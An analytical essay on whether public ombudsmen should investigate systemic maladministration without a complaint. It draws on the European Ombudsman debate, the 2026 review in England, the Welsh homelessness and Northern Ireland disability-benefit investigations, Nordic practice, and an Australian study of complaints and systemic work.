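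Most of these steps are sound, but the last is doubtful because a recurring failure consists of instances of maladministration. On Stein's reading, the ombudsman could investigate one late payment by the Commission but not why the Commission keeps paying late. A reader who commented on the article similarly argued that an ombudsman who can act on either complaints or its own initiative can notice a broader pattern in earlier complaints and investigate it. Even one commenter who supported Stein praised an earlier own-initiative inquiry into late payments, though they stressed that many complaints had preceded it.

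The treaty does set a narrower limit by requiring that an inquiry concern possible maladministration, and a subject can be important without involving any. Another commenter cited a 2019 letter in which O'Reilly asked EU institutions about leave for staff in same-sex couples whose partners have a child. According to the commenter, she mentioned no specific or systemic problem. If that is right, the letter is hard to defend as an inquiry into maladministration, though an ombudsman may reasonably ask for information before deciding whether to open one.

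Stein also complained that the strategic work was political. He quoted the legal scholar Herwig Hofmann, who had warned that systematic use of own-initiative investigations could draw the ombudsman into conflicts between EU institutions. Even appearing to take sides could damage the office's independence, which is a serious risk for an official who can only persuade.

Yet nearly all of Stein's examples began with complaints. A non-governmental organisation complained about the European Central Bank president's membership of a private group of bankers and academics. A journalist complained about access to documents on the expenses of members of the European Parliament, and the campaign group Foodwatch complained about Coca-Cola's sponsorship of Romania's presidency of the Council. The inquiry into former Commission president José Manuel Barroso's job at an investment bank did begin as a strategic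 initiative, but O'Reilly continued it on the basis of three complaints.

Stein was most troubled by the inquiry into Martin Selmayr. The Commission had made him secretary-general, its most senior official, in 2018. The European Parliament passed a resolution comparing the appointment to a coup but did not ask him to resign. Two party delegations then complained to the ombudsman, who found four instances of maladministration. Stein argued that delegations had no right to complain and were using the ombudsman to reverse a defeat in Parliament. The reader who defended O'Reilly answered that the delegations' members were EU citizens like any others.

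Whoever is right about the delegations, the case weakens the argument that complaints keep an ombudsman out of politics. Parties and campaign groups can complain too, and they often choose their subjects for political reasons. One commenter on Stein's article quoted the former Danish ombudsman Hans Gammeltoft-Hansen's view that ombudsmen should stay away from any case on which Parliament had expressed an opinion. Such a rule addresses the political risk directly, whether or not anyone has complained.

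O'Reilly defended her approach in the foreword to *The European Ombudsman Investigated* (2025), a collection of essays on the office. National ombudsmen hear from many people about schools, hospitals and benefits, but the European Ombudsman receives far fewer complaints because most citizens have little direct contact with the EU administration. O'Reilly concluded that the office had to look for possible maladministration that individual complaints could not capture, such as the secrecy of negotiations over EU laws and the movement of officials into companies that lobby their former colleagues. By "strategic" she meant using limited resources to serve long-term aims, as a family does when it manages a budget.

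This is a good reason for the European Ombudsman to act without complaints, but it may not apply to an office that receives tens of thousands of them. O'Reilly also noted that the overwhelming majority of her inquiries each year came from individual complaints, and that some of these inquiries led to wide reforms. After one, the European Medicines Agency began publishing clinical trial results without waiting for requests.

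Stein had hoped that the European Parliament would elect an ombudsman with a narrower view of the role, but it re-elected O'Reilly in 2019. In June 2021 it adopted a new statute for the office, which expressly allows own-initiative inquiries into repeated, systemic or particularly serious maladministration. By Stein's reasoning, this does not settle the question, because a statute cannot enlarge a treaty and only the EU's Court of Justice could give a final ruling on what the treaty means. But the treaty itself tasks Parliament with setting the conditions for the ombudsman's work, after the Commission's opinion and with the Council's consent. The Council, which is one of the institutions the ombudsman investigates, agreed to the text. The ombudsman has therefore had explicit legal authority to investigate recurring failures since 2021, but the statute does not set out how to choose among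 them.

### The review in England

The argument reopened in Britain in March 2026. The Ethics and Integrity Commission, which replaced the Committee on Standards in Public Life in October 2025, chose public ombudsmen as the subject of its first review. It had in mind scandals such as the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system and the infection of NHS patients with contaminated blood. According to its *Ombudsman Review*, the commission is examining whether ombudsmen should do more to investigate systemic issues before they escalate. The terms of reference also cover how to balance such investigations with individual complaints and what oversight any new powers would need. The call for evidence closed on 30 April, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ethics and Integrity Commission issues call for evidence*.

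The Commission asked about an alternative to the own-initiative power, in which the government would share the right to start an investigation and could direct the ombudsman to examine a particular systemic failure. This would answer the objection that one official could choose any target, and ministers might prefer it to another long public inquiry.

The Ombudsman Association (2026), which represents ombudsmen in the UK and Ireland, objected that the government is one of the bodies the ombudsman investigates, and argued that no such body should have control over the office. If a minister ordered an investigation into a previous government's actions, the public could suspect a political motive even if the minister had none. The Association had already turned down one applicant for membership partly because of a similar proposed power. It also saw no benefit in ministers having this power,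 since an ombudsman with an own-initiative power could respond to a scandal anyway.

The independence objection is convincing. A government that could direct the ombudsman could steer investigations towards its opponents and occupy the office's staff with subjects it found harmless. It would still be unlikely to order an inquiry into a failure it wanted to hide. A referral from Parliament, like the one from British Columbia's legislature, would raise fewer problems, because the ombudsman already answers to Parliament.

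Fergusson, a member of the Ethics and Integrity Commission, reported on its progress in a post on 2 November 2026. By then the Commission had heard from more than 150 members of the public, as well as from ombudsmen, government departments and academics. He wrote that the powers in Wales and Northern Ireland had had a "manifestly positive impact" on uncovering maladministration against vulnerable people who might be unable to complain, but he gave no figures to support this.

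He also repeated the main worry of 2015, that ombudsmen could divert resources from individuals to "grand-ideas and structural change". The pressure on resources may be growing, because ombudsmen are receiving more cases, partly as a result of artificial intelligence. Fergusson praised what offices already do outside their casework without an own-initiative power. The Public Service Ombudsman, for example, has reported on care for people with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the Housing Ombudsman has issued a code that governs how social landlords handle complaints. He thought more collaboration and more "pre-emptive action" could address the problems respondents had raised.

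These remarks are compatible with recommending a full own-initiative power, a limited one like the 2015 compromise, or better use of existing powers. The Commission plans to publish its final report in February 2027. If it recommends an own-initiative power over government departments, Parliament would have to amend the 1967 Act to create it.

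## The case for investigating without a complaint

A public body can treat many people badly and still receive few complaints. Chris Gill, an academic who writes about ombudsmen, gives three reasons for letting an ombudsman investigate anyway: most dissatisfied people never reach an ombudsman, vulnerable people are the least likely to do so, and ombudsmen examine whether public bodies treat people fairly, while auditors and inspectors mostly examine other things. The ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland both first used their own-initiative powers to investigate how officials decide whether vulnerable people get help. Both found systemic maladministration, though people had noticed both failures more than Gill's argument might suggest.

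### Who complains

By Gill's figures, about half of dissatisfied people complain, and 27% of those go on to an ombudsman, so an ombudsman would hear from about one dissatisfied person in seven. The share of public bodies' failures that reach an ombudsman may differ, because some people resent correct decisions and others accept wrong ones that look right to them. For a hidden failure, such as the theft of free lottery tickets in Ontario, the share could be far below one in seven.

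Before complaining to an ombudsman, people have to notice that something has gone wrong, blame the public body rather than themselves or bad luck, find out where to complain, and usually wait for the body's answer. They can give up at any of these steps. Someone who is ill, in debt or sleeping on a friend's sofa has more urgent things to do, and may depend on the officials they would be complaining about.

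Margaret Kelly, the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman, cited Gill on this point in *PIP and the Value of Further Evidence* (2021), her report on a disability benefit. She thought it "highly likely" that unremedied injustice was significantly more common among vulnerable claimants than in the wider population. She inferred this from such claimants' difficulty in using complaint procedures and did not measure it. Ombudsmen elsewhere have acted on similar reasoning. In a 2020 survey by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, the areas that offices reported investigating during the pandemic included the treatment of prisoners in Denmark and immigration rights in Finland.

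While Wales was still drafting its law, the legal scholar Richard Kirkham similarly argued in *The Proactive Model of the Ombudsman* that the power to investigate without a complaint lets an ombudsman uncover wrongdoing sooner and help people who are less likely to complain. But he thought the Welsh ombudsman should have to produce evidence that the power brought real gains.

### Homelessness decisions in Wales

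Under Welsh housing law, a council must assess anyone who is homeless or at risk of homelessness and decide what help it owes them. A person who disagrees with the decision has 21 days to ask the council for a review, and the council normally has eight weeks to complete it. After that, the person can appeal to the county court, but only on a point of law.

In 2018–19, councils in Wales helped more than 31,000 households with homelessness. Yet Nick Bennett, then the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, wrote in *Homelessness Reviewed* (2021) that he received very few complaints about it. He suspected that people did not know they could complain to him, or were unable to.

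Bennett also had firmer evidence of a problem, from freedom-of-information requests that the housing charity Shelter Cymru had sent to all 22 councils. The replies showed people had asked for just over 400 reviews in 2017–18, about 1.4% of assessments, and councils had overturned 155 of the decisions, or 38%. Cardiff overturned about half of its reviewed decisions every year. He thought these councils might be repeating the same mistakes without learning from them.

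The review figures suggest that Gill's average does not fit this service well. If half of all dissatisfied applicants had asked for a review, fewer than 3% of applicants would have been dissatisfied, which is hard to believe of a service that decides who gets help with housing.

Bennett decided that investigating all 22 councils during the pandemic would be impractical, and chose three. Cardiff had carried out the most assessments and received the most review requests, 185 in 2017–18. Wrexham had received 50, one of the highest numbers in Wales, but had overturned only 14% of the decisions, and Bennett wanted to know why. Assessments in Carmarthenshire, a largely rural county, had risen by almost 19% in a year, and its council was one of those that had not answered Shelter Cymru.

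The office asked each council for 5% of its reviews, with a minimum of 20, and 10% of its overturned decisions, with a minimum of 10, all from 2018 to 2021. Bennett wanted the sample to be large enough to carry statistical weight, but it was not random, because the councils picked the files themselves and could have left out the worst cases. Many of Carmarthenshire's files were also substantially incomplete, and some lacked the letters that tell applicants what help the council owes them. Bennett described the kinds of failure he found, with examples, rather than how often each one occurred.

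The files at all three councils contained no evidence that officials had considered applicants' human rights or the councils' duties under equality law. All three were slow to make decisions, and one took five months to complete a review that overturned its original decision. Officials also overlooked information they already had. One council decided that an elderly woman had made herself intentionally homeless by leaving the family home. She had left after learning that her husband was accused of child abuse, and he had refused to move out. She stayed with other people for several months before a review reversed the decision. Officials placed some victims of domestic abuse near the abuser or the abuser's associates. They also made people apply for a formal review of mistakes that a check with another department would have corrected.

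Bennett concluded that several of these failures were systemic maladministration, including the repeated failure to take relevant information into account. In a press release, *Ombudsman publishes his first ever own initiative investigation* (2021), the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales warned that people facing homelessness were at risk of "grave injustice". Bennett also found that the three councils had generally met their statutory duties. These findings are compatible because maladministration need not be unlawful, but the press release gives a harsher impression than the full report.

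The investigation also helps explain why so few people complained. Some were afraid the council would treat them worse if they asked for a review. Letters were often confusing, and some applicants had no postal address. People who had been homeless told Shelter Cymru's "Take Notice" project that the letters mentioned the right to a review but not who could help with one. One thought that asking for help from the council that had just refused it "may be futile".

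The law probably discouraged some complaints too. The Welsh ombudsman normally cannot investigate if the person could reasonably have gone to court. Bennett decided that it was unreasonable to expect this of homeless people, who have little money and struggle to get legal aid. But an applicant who had received a letter about reviews and the county court would have had little reason to think of the ombudsman.

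All three councils agreed to Bennett's recommendations. He invited the other 19 to consider them, but could not make formal recommendations to councils he had not investigated. In November 2023, the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales (2023) published a follow-up on the improvements councils had made and identified opportunities for more.

### Disability benefits in Northern Ireland

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a benefit that helps people aged 16 to 64 with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. In Northern Ireland, a private company, Capita, assesses claimants for the Department for Communities. A Capita assessor reads the claim form, usually meets the claimant, and advises the department on how far the person's condition limits 12 everyday activities. A case manager in the department then decides the claim. Claimants who disagree can ask the department to reconsider,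 and then appeal to an independent tribunal. When someone appeals, the department looks at the claim once more. If it makes a better offer and the claimant accepts, the appeal "lapses" and the tribunal never hears it.

Kelly's predecessor as ombudsman, Marie Anderson, proposed this investigation in January 2019 after a spike in complaints to her office. Tribunals were also overturning about 55% of the decisions they heard. The department drew the opposite conclusion from complaints, replying that it investigated each one fully and was reassured by how few it had received since introducing the benefit in 2016.

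The investigation began in June 2019 and focused on "further evidence", meaning anything beyond the claim form and the face-to-face meeting, such as a doctor's report. Investigators examined the claims of 100 people, 51 whose appeals had lapsed and 49 who had complained about the service. They filled in a standard checklist for each person, listened to recordings of some telephone calls, and visited Capita and the department. An outside expert in public law advised on the method.

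The office chose these two groups, rather than a random sample, because they would show how officials had handled evidence at each stage and because the department had found no fault of its own in the lapsed appeals. Everyone in the sample had appealed or complained, so the results cannot show how common the failures were among the 250,000 claims registered since 2016.

Claimants named the health professionals who knew their condition best, and the letters they received led many to believe that Capita would contact those professionals. At its initial review, Capita requested further evidence in only 35 of the 100 claims. It held face-to-face consultations in 96, and requested more evidence at that stage in one. Assessors most often recorded that they had not asked because the evidence was unlikely to arrive in time. Capita also considered the number and speed of completed reports when awarding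 bonuses. The department's case managers could have requested evidence themselves, but never did for a first decision or reconsideration in the sample.

Deciding whether an official has judged a claim badly is harder than counting requests for evidence. The investigators looked at how officials had reached their decisions, rather than reassessing how disabled each claimant was. They compared this with the Principles of Good Administration, a published standard that requires officials to take account of everything relevant, give reasons and keep proper records. They criticised cases where an assessor gave no weight to a doctor's evidence without explaining why, or a case manager accepted advice that contradicted the file without querying it.

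One claimant with Parkinson's disease scored no points, although the file contained evidence from the claimant's doctor. The assessor did not explain why this evidence was apparently given no weight. After the claimant appealed, the department offered the standard rate for daily living and the higher rate for mobility. A claimant with schizophrenia was also refused, and later sent a second letter from a psychiatrist with the same content as the first, which the assessor already had. Capita then changed its advice, relying on the second letter and a doctor's report that had been available from the start, and the department offered an award.

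In the schizophrenia case, officials reached different conclusions from essentially the same evidence. The department often attributed reversals to "new" evidence from claimants. Kelly found that the evidence, or the person who could supply it, had often been available from the start. She accepted that two professionals may reasonably disagree, but objected that the department had not properly analysed why its decisions changed, and so could not tell how often unexplained disagreement was the cause.

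This method is better at catching poorly explained decisions than wrong ones, because an assessor who misjudged a claim but wrote a plausible explanation might escape criticism. A later reversal is useful evidence that the first decision was wrong, but not proof. In Wales, for example, Shelter Cymru had heard of councils reconsidering decisions because they could not afford to defend them in court.

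Kelly counted poor judgments as a systemic failure if the same fault had occurred repeatedly and was likely to recur, or if a series of faults had occurred throughout the process. The faults did not have to affect most cases, but she left one-off errors out of the report. This test suits a sample of disputed claims, which can show that a fault recurs but not how common it is. A finding of systemic maladministration could therefore mean that a fault affected 5% of all claims or 50%.

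The investigation also undermined the department's confidence in its low number of complaints. When people complained about Capita, the department relied on Capita's assurances, and sometimes did not have a copy of the original complaint. People who complained that nobody had contacted their doctor usually learned only that this had been a clinical decision for the assessor. Kelly believed that these responses could lead claimants, and the people helping them, to stop complaining. The department's statistics were also unreliable. In January 2020 it told a claimant that Capita sought further medical evidence in about half of all claims, when the correct figure for that month was about a quarter.

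Kelly found systemic maladministration and made 33 recommendations. In the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman's follow-up report, *PIP and the Value of Further Evidence* (2023), she welcomed "considerable action" by the department but wanted more. According to the office's summary, the department had a better process for investigating complaints about further evidence, but its decision letters were still hard to understand and claimants still could not tell whether anyone would contact their doctors.

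### Would auditors have found the same things?

The Northern Ireland Audit Office was studying PIP at the same time. Its report, *The Management and Delivery of the Personal Independence Payment Contract*, covers how the department managed its contract with Capita and whether the benefit gave value for money. The auditors chose not to look in detail at further evidence or complaints because the ombudsman was already investigating them. This is the division of labour that Gill describes, but it does not show that auditors would have missed the problem without the ombudsman.

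An independent reviewer had already reported continuing concerns about further evidence in December 2020, six months before Kelly published, and Kelly fully supported those findings. Kelly's main contribution as ombudsman was to follow individual claims through the system. Her office could retrieve the files itself and compare what officials had told claimants with what they had done.

Similarly, the national auditors in Wales published a report in 2020 on how well public bodies worked together to help people sleeping rough. But Bennett's investigators read the letters councils had sent to individual applicants and asked whether those people could have understood them. Auditors could do this kind of work, but they would have to examine how officials treat particular people as well as how a service performs.

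### Does silence mean satisfaction?

One objection to Gill's argument is that people may be silent because they are content. An ombudsman who treats silence as suspicious can find grounds to suspect anyone. Bennett's reasoning comes close to making any number of complaints or reviews grounds for suspicion. He took a lack of complaints as a sign that people might not know their rights, and thought that councils with few reviews might not be publicising them. He also saw every request for a review as a sign of dissatisfaction, though he accepted that a high number might reflect good communication.

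The number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of whether decisions are sound. The share of reviewed decisions that councils overturned is much better evidence, because somebody looked at those decisions again, but it covers only people who asked for a review. If every overturned decision in Wales in 2017–18 was an error and every unchallenged decision was right, councils got about 0.5% of assessments wrong. If unchallenged decisions were wrong as often as challenged ones, the figure was 38%. The true figure is probably nearer 0.5%, since people are more likely to challenge bad decisions, but the fear and confusion that Bennett found make it unsafe to assume that the unchallenged decisions were sound.

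Reading the files of people who had never objected could have narrowed this range, but neither office appears to have done so. Bennett's sampling formula was based on reviewed cases, and everyone in the Northern Ireland sample had appealed or complained. Both ombudsmen used a power to act without complaints mainly to study people who had objected to a decision. This was a sensible way to find out why decisions go wrong, because investigators can compare two judgments of the same case when a decision has been reversed. But it does not show how officials treated people who never objected, who are the main concern of Gill's argument.

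Another objection is that advocacy groups can speak for people who do not complain. The two investigations partly support this. Shelter Cymru collected the figures that raised Bennett's suspicions, and its caseworkers supplied many of his examples. In Northern Ireland, investigators met advice centres and charities, including Mencap and Parkinson's UK. After the department twice refused an award to a claimant with anxiety and a personality disorder, a Belfast tribunal support service helped the claimant win one on appeal.

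An advocate's first duty is to the client, who usually wants a home or a benefit rather than a reformed system. Shelter Cymru successfully challenged many decisions, but councils often settled the cases informally before they reached court, so there were few judgments from which other councils could learn what they were doing wrong. Advocates also cannot help people who never find them. An ombudsman could reduce the first problem by accepting complaints about general patterns from charities, as the European Ombudsman does from campaign groups. This might uncover much of what own-initiative investigations would, provided that a charity already works in the area and has noticed the problem.

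A charity also lacks the ombudsman's power to obtain evidence. Carmarthenshire did not answer Shelter Cymru's request for its review figures. When the ombudsman asked for files, the council had to produce them, and the missing letters became part of his findings.

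## How Nordic offices choose topics, and whether they find the right ones

Swedish ombudsmen could act without a complaint about two centuries before ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland could, and Sweden's neighbours have similar offices. Nordic experience can help show whether an office can find recurring failures without complaints to lead it to them. Complaints still supply most of the leads, but Nordic ombudsmen also inspect authorities, choose themes and follow the news. Some of their most useful findings concern matters that an affected person could hardly have seen.

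### Sweden's few initiatives

The Swedish parliament appoints four ombudsmen, each responsible for a group of authorities, and they decide for themselves what to review and when. Besides answering complaints, they inspect authorities and open own-initiative investigations, which they call "initiatives". In 2025 more than 99% of their supervisory cases began with a complaint, according to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Complaints rose by about 32% that year, the largest annual increase in the office's history. The ombudsmen also decided to open twice as many initiatives as in 2024.

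Even after doubling in 2025, initiatives made up at most about one in 300 of the Swedish ombudsman's new cases, by a rough calculation. Konstitutionsutskottet's *Justitieombudsmännens ämbetsberättelse*, the yearly review by the Swedish parliament's constitution committee, reports 11,703 new cases in 2024, of which 11,658 were complaints and 45 were initiatives and inspections. The office made 19 ordinary inspections that year and 16 of places of detention under a United Nations treaty against torture. It numbers the detention inspections in a separate series, so they may not be among the 45. There were 26 initiatives if the detention inspections are left out of the 45, and 10 if they are counted. Doubling these figures gives 20 to 52 initiatives in 2025, when the office registered 15,429 new cases.

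This share understates how much initiatives matter, because the office looks closely at only a few complaints. An ombudsman can close a complaint without asking the authority for a written response, and usually does. In 2025 the office requested a written response in 488 cases, equal to about 3% of the number it received. If every initiative led to such a request, initiatives would have made up between 4% and 11% of the cases that the office examined in depth.

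One case can also concern many people. Katarina Påhlsson, the ombudsman who oversees Sweden's debt-collecting Enforcement Authority, reported that it left more than half of its 1.5 million calls in 2024 unanswered. That review counts as one case in the statistics, the same as a complaint about one late letter. The chief ombudsman, Erik Nymansson, told the committee in March 2026 that the office's greatest contribution may be that when it criticises one authority, others learn how to act.

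However, a decision on a complaint can have the same reach, so reach alone is not a reason to prefer initiatives. Initiatives are particularly valuable for subjects that complaints would probably not have raised, such as a computer system that helps Swedish district courts write their judgments in criminal cases. The National Courts Administration launched it in October 2022 with several faults, some of them very serious. Påhlsson reviewed it on her own initiative and found that judges sometimes had obvious difficulty wording the verdict the court had decided on. A defendant would see only the finished judgment and would have little reason to suspect the software.

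### Where the Swedish leads come from

Nymansson, one of Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen, told the parliament's Committee on the Constitution at its hearing on the office's 2025 report (*Justitieombudsmännens ämbetsberättelse*) that the office learns about failings mainly through complaints. A typical inquiry starts with a run of complaints and then widens. In 2023 many people began to complain that the Health and Social Care Inspectorate, which supervises hospitals and care homes, was slow to release public documents. The constitution requires authorities to release them promptly. Nymansson criticised the inspectorate in decisions on these complaints, inspected it late in 2024, and concluded that the problem was structural.

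The ombudsman returned to the Health and Social Care Inspectorate in September 2025. The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Inspektion av Inspektionen för vård och omsorg den 11 september 2025* (2025) records that the inspectorate had opened an online service for requests, started work on a single system for handling them, and improved its statistics, having previously lacked exact figures on its requests for documents. A significant share of requests still took too long. Complainants knew only that their own requests were late, and it took an inspection to find that the inspectorate itself had not known the size of the problem. Ontario's lottery corporation had similarly kept no count of complaints against each retailer.

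Complaints can also reveal a pattern without showing how far it extends. Thomas Norling, who oversees social services, noticed that complaints about the handling of support for people with certain disabilities had risen from 100 in 2015 to 239 in 2025. He looked more closely and found municipalities repeatedly breaking basic rules of procedure. One municipality refused a person's application for personal assistance again after each of three court rulings sent the case back, and the person waited more than four years for a final answer. Norling then worried about whether the municipalities he had criticised were representative of those he had not reviewed. Nick Bennett faced the same uncertainty in Wales after examining three of 22 councils. More complaints will not resolve it, because a municipality can make bad decisions without its residents complaining.

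Påhlsson instead concentrates for a time on chosen themes. One has been guardians, who manage money and legal matters for people who cannot do so because of poor health. Few complaints concern guardians, but the people affected are often vulnerable, and some would find it hard to complain about the person who acts for them. Påhlsson found that Stockholm's supervising committee did not check how many clients its guardians had in other municipalities, so it could not tell whether a guardian had taken on too many. In another case, the committee had taken almost a year to audit a guardian's accounts.

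That second case began with a complaint. A theme may lead to an initiative, but it can also help an ombudsman decide which complaints to investigate fully. This choice matters a great deal when an office examines about 3% of its cases in depth, and the statistics do not record it. Complainants supply nearly all the cases, but the figure of 99% exaggerates how far they determine what the office works on, because the ombudsmen decide which few to pursue.

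Inspections take the ombudsmen furthest from the complaints. In 2025 the office made 18 ordinary inspections and 18 of places of detention. Some were of bodies that no ombudsman had inspected before, such as the tax agency's criminal investigation division. The reasons for choosing a site vary:

- Per Lennerbrant, then the ombudsman for the police and much of local government, inspected the unit that licenses Stockholm's bars and restaurants to serve alcohol. A government agency had warned that municipal licensing was at risk of infiltration.
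- Påhlsson sent inspectors to remand centres and prisons because a shortage of places had led the prison service to make many more prisoners share cells. Eleven of these visits in 2024 were unannounced.
- Nymansson ordered inspections of four forensic psychiatric clinics and four general ones, and found that conditions varied greatly between regions.

The prison visits show that inspections can find problems that complaints don't reveal, even where people complain a lot. Swedish prisoners send the ombudsmen more complaints than any other group, and overcrowding is a common subject. A prisoner can describe a frightening cellmate, but cannot easily find out how the prison service pairs people. The inspectors found that staff matched cellmates badly or not at all, and that nobody was systematically monitoring how cell-sharing worked. Påhlsson remarked that prisoners and staff had given much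 the same account. This agreement made the findings stronger than they would have been in a dispute between a complainant and an authority.

Sweden also has less of the regular inspection that opponents of own-initiative powers prefer. The constitution committee regards the ombudsmen's work as an extraordinary safeguard that should supplement ordinary regulators. It has noted that the police and the prison service have no such regulator, although prisons attract the most complaints and complaints about the police rose the most in 2025. The government has commissioned a review of this gap, due on 17 December 2026. Until the gap is filled, an ombudsman who left prison inspections to a regulator would often leave prisons uninspected.

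### Denmark, Finland and Norway

The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman describes finding recurring errors as one of the main aims of its own-initiative work. It says it mainly chooses subjects that are of fundamental public importance, that matter greatly to citizens' legal rights, or in which authorities may have made serious errors. It watches local and national media, and interest groups and committees of practising lawyers and accountants tell it about repeated mistakes. The lawyers and accountants handle many clients' cases, so they can recognise a mistake that each client would take for bad luck. The ombudsman also sets yearly themes for the parts of the office that deal with monitoring visits, children and taxation.

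Once the office has a subject, it sometimes reviews a number of the authority's cases and sometimes asks the authority to explain its practice, its reading of the law or its processing times. A case review can show that an error recurs even if nobody affected has objected. As with the Welsh and Northern Irish samples, though, it cannot show how common the error is unless the cases reviewed are typical.

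Under the Danish method, the office can also look into a matter and drop it without ever contacting the authority, so following a weak lead takes little effort. Under the stricter Welsh test, an office could follow such a lead only as a preliminary look.

The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman also tries to reach people who would not write to the office. In the office's report for 2025, the new ombudsman, Christian Britten Lundblad, described visiting legal-aid groups and other organisations in direct contact with vulnerable people, such as Gadejuristen ("the street lawyer"). Complaints reached a record of about 7,100 that year, up from about 6,000 in 2024, but the visits are still needed because the extra complaints may come from people who already knew how to complain.

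Finland's ombudsman received 7,321 complaints in 2025, the second-highest total ever, according to the Finnish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Over 7,000 complaints received by Parliamentary Ombudsman* (2026). Complaints about foreign nationals more than tripled, from 117 to 392, and over half of them were about delays at the immigration service. The office responded with reprimands in individual cases and with initiatives on the general problem. Delays that cause a sudden rise in complaints are the easiest recurring failure for a complaint-led office to notice, because applicants know that they are still waiting. Errors inside a decision are harder for applicants to see, which is one reason a Finnish inquiry into automated tax decisions is of interest.

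Norway's parliament decided in 1962 to appoint an ombudsman. Anyone who believes that a public body has wronged them can complain once that body has finished with the case, but the office can look closely at only some of the complaints, according to Sivilombudet's *Årsmelding 2025* (2025). As in Sweden, the office has to choose which ones.

### A radio story about school fines

A recent Swedish case shows how an office can take up allegations from the news and test them. When a school breaks the rules, the Schools Inspectorate can order its operator to fix the problem and can threaten a fine. If the operator ignores the order, the inspectorate has to apply to have the fine imposed. In December 2024 several radio programmes alleged that it rarely did so.

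Nymansson compared this claim with statistics on the inspectorate's website and decided to investigate. He obtained documents from several cases and reviewed how the inspectorate had used its power to apply for fines. The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Review of the Swedish Schools Inspectorate’s use of the possibility to apply* (28 August 2025) found no reason to criticise the inspectorate in those cases. But Nymansson warned that schools would have less reason to obey if they came to think the inspectorate would not carry out its threats, which could in time damage confidence in its supervision.

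The warning is consistent with finding nothing wrong in the individual decisions. Each decision not to seek a fine may be defensible, perhaps because the school was slowly improving, but a long series of them can still lead schools to stop taking the threat of a fine seriously. Reading files one at a time is a good way to judge the individual decisions. Judging the effect on schools would require comparing how they behave when they expect a fine and when they do not. Nymansson described this effect as a risk and did not claim to have shown it.

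Skolinspektionen may rarely seek fines because most schools comply. Its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, states that the great majority of schools have corrected their faults by the time it follows up. If so, even a strict inspectorate would seek few fines. A more informative figure is the share of schools still in breach against which it applied for a fine.

Complaints would have been a poor guide here. A parent may notice that a school has not improved, but would have little reason to find out whether the inspectorate had threatened a fine and then dropped the matter. The radio programmes gave the ombudsman a subject that affected families were unlikely to bring him. It was not a bad choice just because he found no fault. An office that found fault every time would probably be investigating only what it already knew to be wrong. The inspectorate is also better placed to answer its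 critics now that an outsider has read its files.

### Do newsworthy failures crowd out dull ones?

Ombudsmen in other countries also rely on the news. In the International Ombudsman Institute's European survey, in which 20 offices had the power to open their own investigations, the media were the most common source of topics, with seven responses. The next most common answer, with five, was that the topic was in the public interest. Other offices mentioned the public and non-governmental organisations, their own inspections, parliamentary committees and anonymous complaints, and one had received a topic from its prime minister.

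These numbers are too small to rank the sources with confidence. "The public interest" is also a reason for choosing a topic rather than a source of topics, so an office that read about a scandal and thought it important could have given either answer. Still, an office with limited staff would plausibly often start from the newspapers, since journalists have already found the victims and some of the evidence.

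Offices risk neglecting failures that make poor news stories. A confusing letter sent to 50,000 people may do more harm in total than one shocking case, but a journalist would choose the shocking case. The examples that offices gave in the survey lean towards prominent subjects, such as immigrant rights, police violence and possible complicity in the secret transfer of terrorism suspects. But they include contaminated farmland and the way health services learn from complaints too. Offices may also have mentioned the cases they were proudest of.

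Topics in the news also lose relevance, which puts pressure on an investigation's timetable. Most offices in the survey took about six months on average, but one tried to finish while the topic was still relevant and had completed a recent investigation in three weeks. Three weeks may be enough to establish what happened in one incident, but it would rarely be enough to collect a large set of files and find out how often something goes wrong.

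Striking language can attract more attention than the facts warrant. The leaders of Kumla, a Swedish municipality, urged their staff to "challenge" the principle that official documents are public. Lennerbrant told the committee that his office had reacted instinctively to this and opened a review. The municipality explained that it had only meant that staff should check more carefully whether documents contained secret information. Lennerbrant criticised the choice of words and told the municipality to be more careful if its checks had been inadequate. The review was justified because staff could have taken the instruction literally, but it dealt more with a clumsy phrase than with a widespread failure.

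Sweden's record is still somewhat reassuring. Much of what its ombudsmen investigated in 2025 was mundane, including guardians' accounts, telephone queues and the places where people can pay for an identity card in cash. Nymansson used his own-initiative power to inspect the signs at a military shooting range in Falun. The signs implied that the public could never enter the area, although entry was forbidden only during shooting. Probably nobody had complained, because people misled by the signs would have stayed away.

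News stories also vary in how useful they are as leads. The Canadian broadcast on lottery insiders gave Ontario's ombudsman a much better lead than a single angry customer could have. An office can reduce the bias by checking whether each story points to a cause that would affect other people, and by reserving some of its time for subjects from other sources.

It is harder to establish whether offices find the right topics overall, because nobody has a full list of the recurring failures in a country's public services to compare with the ones ombudsmen chose. An office could partly test its choices by inspecting a few randomly selected authorities each year. If it found serious failures there as often as in the places it had chosen on suspicion, its selection method would be adding little. Lennerbrant's visits to bodies that nobody had inspected before partly resemble this test, though he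 chose the bodies himself.

### Complaints and systemic work over 28 years

Opponents of own-initiative powers tend to see systemic investigations and individual complaints as competing for the same staff. In *An empirical study on the systemic investigations function of the commonwealth ombudsman*, Anita Stuhmcke (2009) used figures from Australia's national ombudsman to test the hypotheses that the office was making increasing use of systemic investigations and that this work was linked to its handling of individual complaints.

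She built two datasets, one of the office's formal reports and own-motion investigations from 1978 to 2005 and one of individual complaints, and compared them over time. The office had increased its systemic work, moving from reacting to complaints towards fixing the systems behind them. She also found that the two roles supported each other, which she called "a symbiotic relationship".

The study covers one office, and its systemic data cover only part of that office's work on wider problems. A telephone call that persuaded a department to change a form, for example, would not appear among the formal reports. Figures from a single office also cannot show how many more complaints it would have resolved if it had done no systemic work. Stuhmcke's finding counts against the assumption that an office must give up one role to take on the other, since this office combined them for nearly three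 decades. It does not refute the worry about resources, because an investigator who spends a month on a systemic inquiry cannot spend that month on complaints.

Sweden's figures for 2025 are consistent with this. Complaints rose by a third and the number of new initiatives doubled, but the average time for cases that the office referred to authorities fell from 346 days to 306. The office had also changed how it worked, for example by letting its legal experts close simple cases themselves, so the improvement is not evidence that initiatives speed up complaints. There were also at most a few dozen initiatives, too few to compete much with complaints, and a much larger programme might have slowed complaints down.

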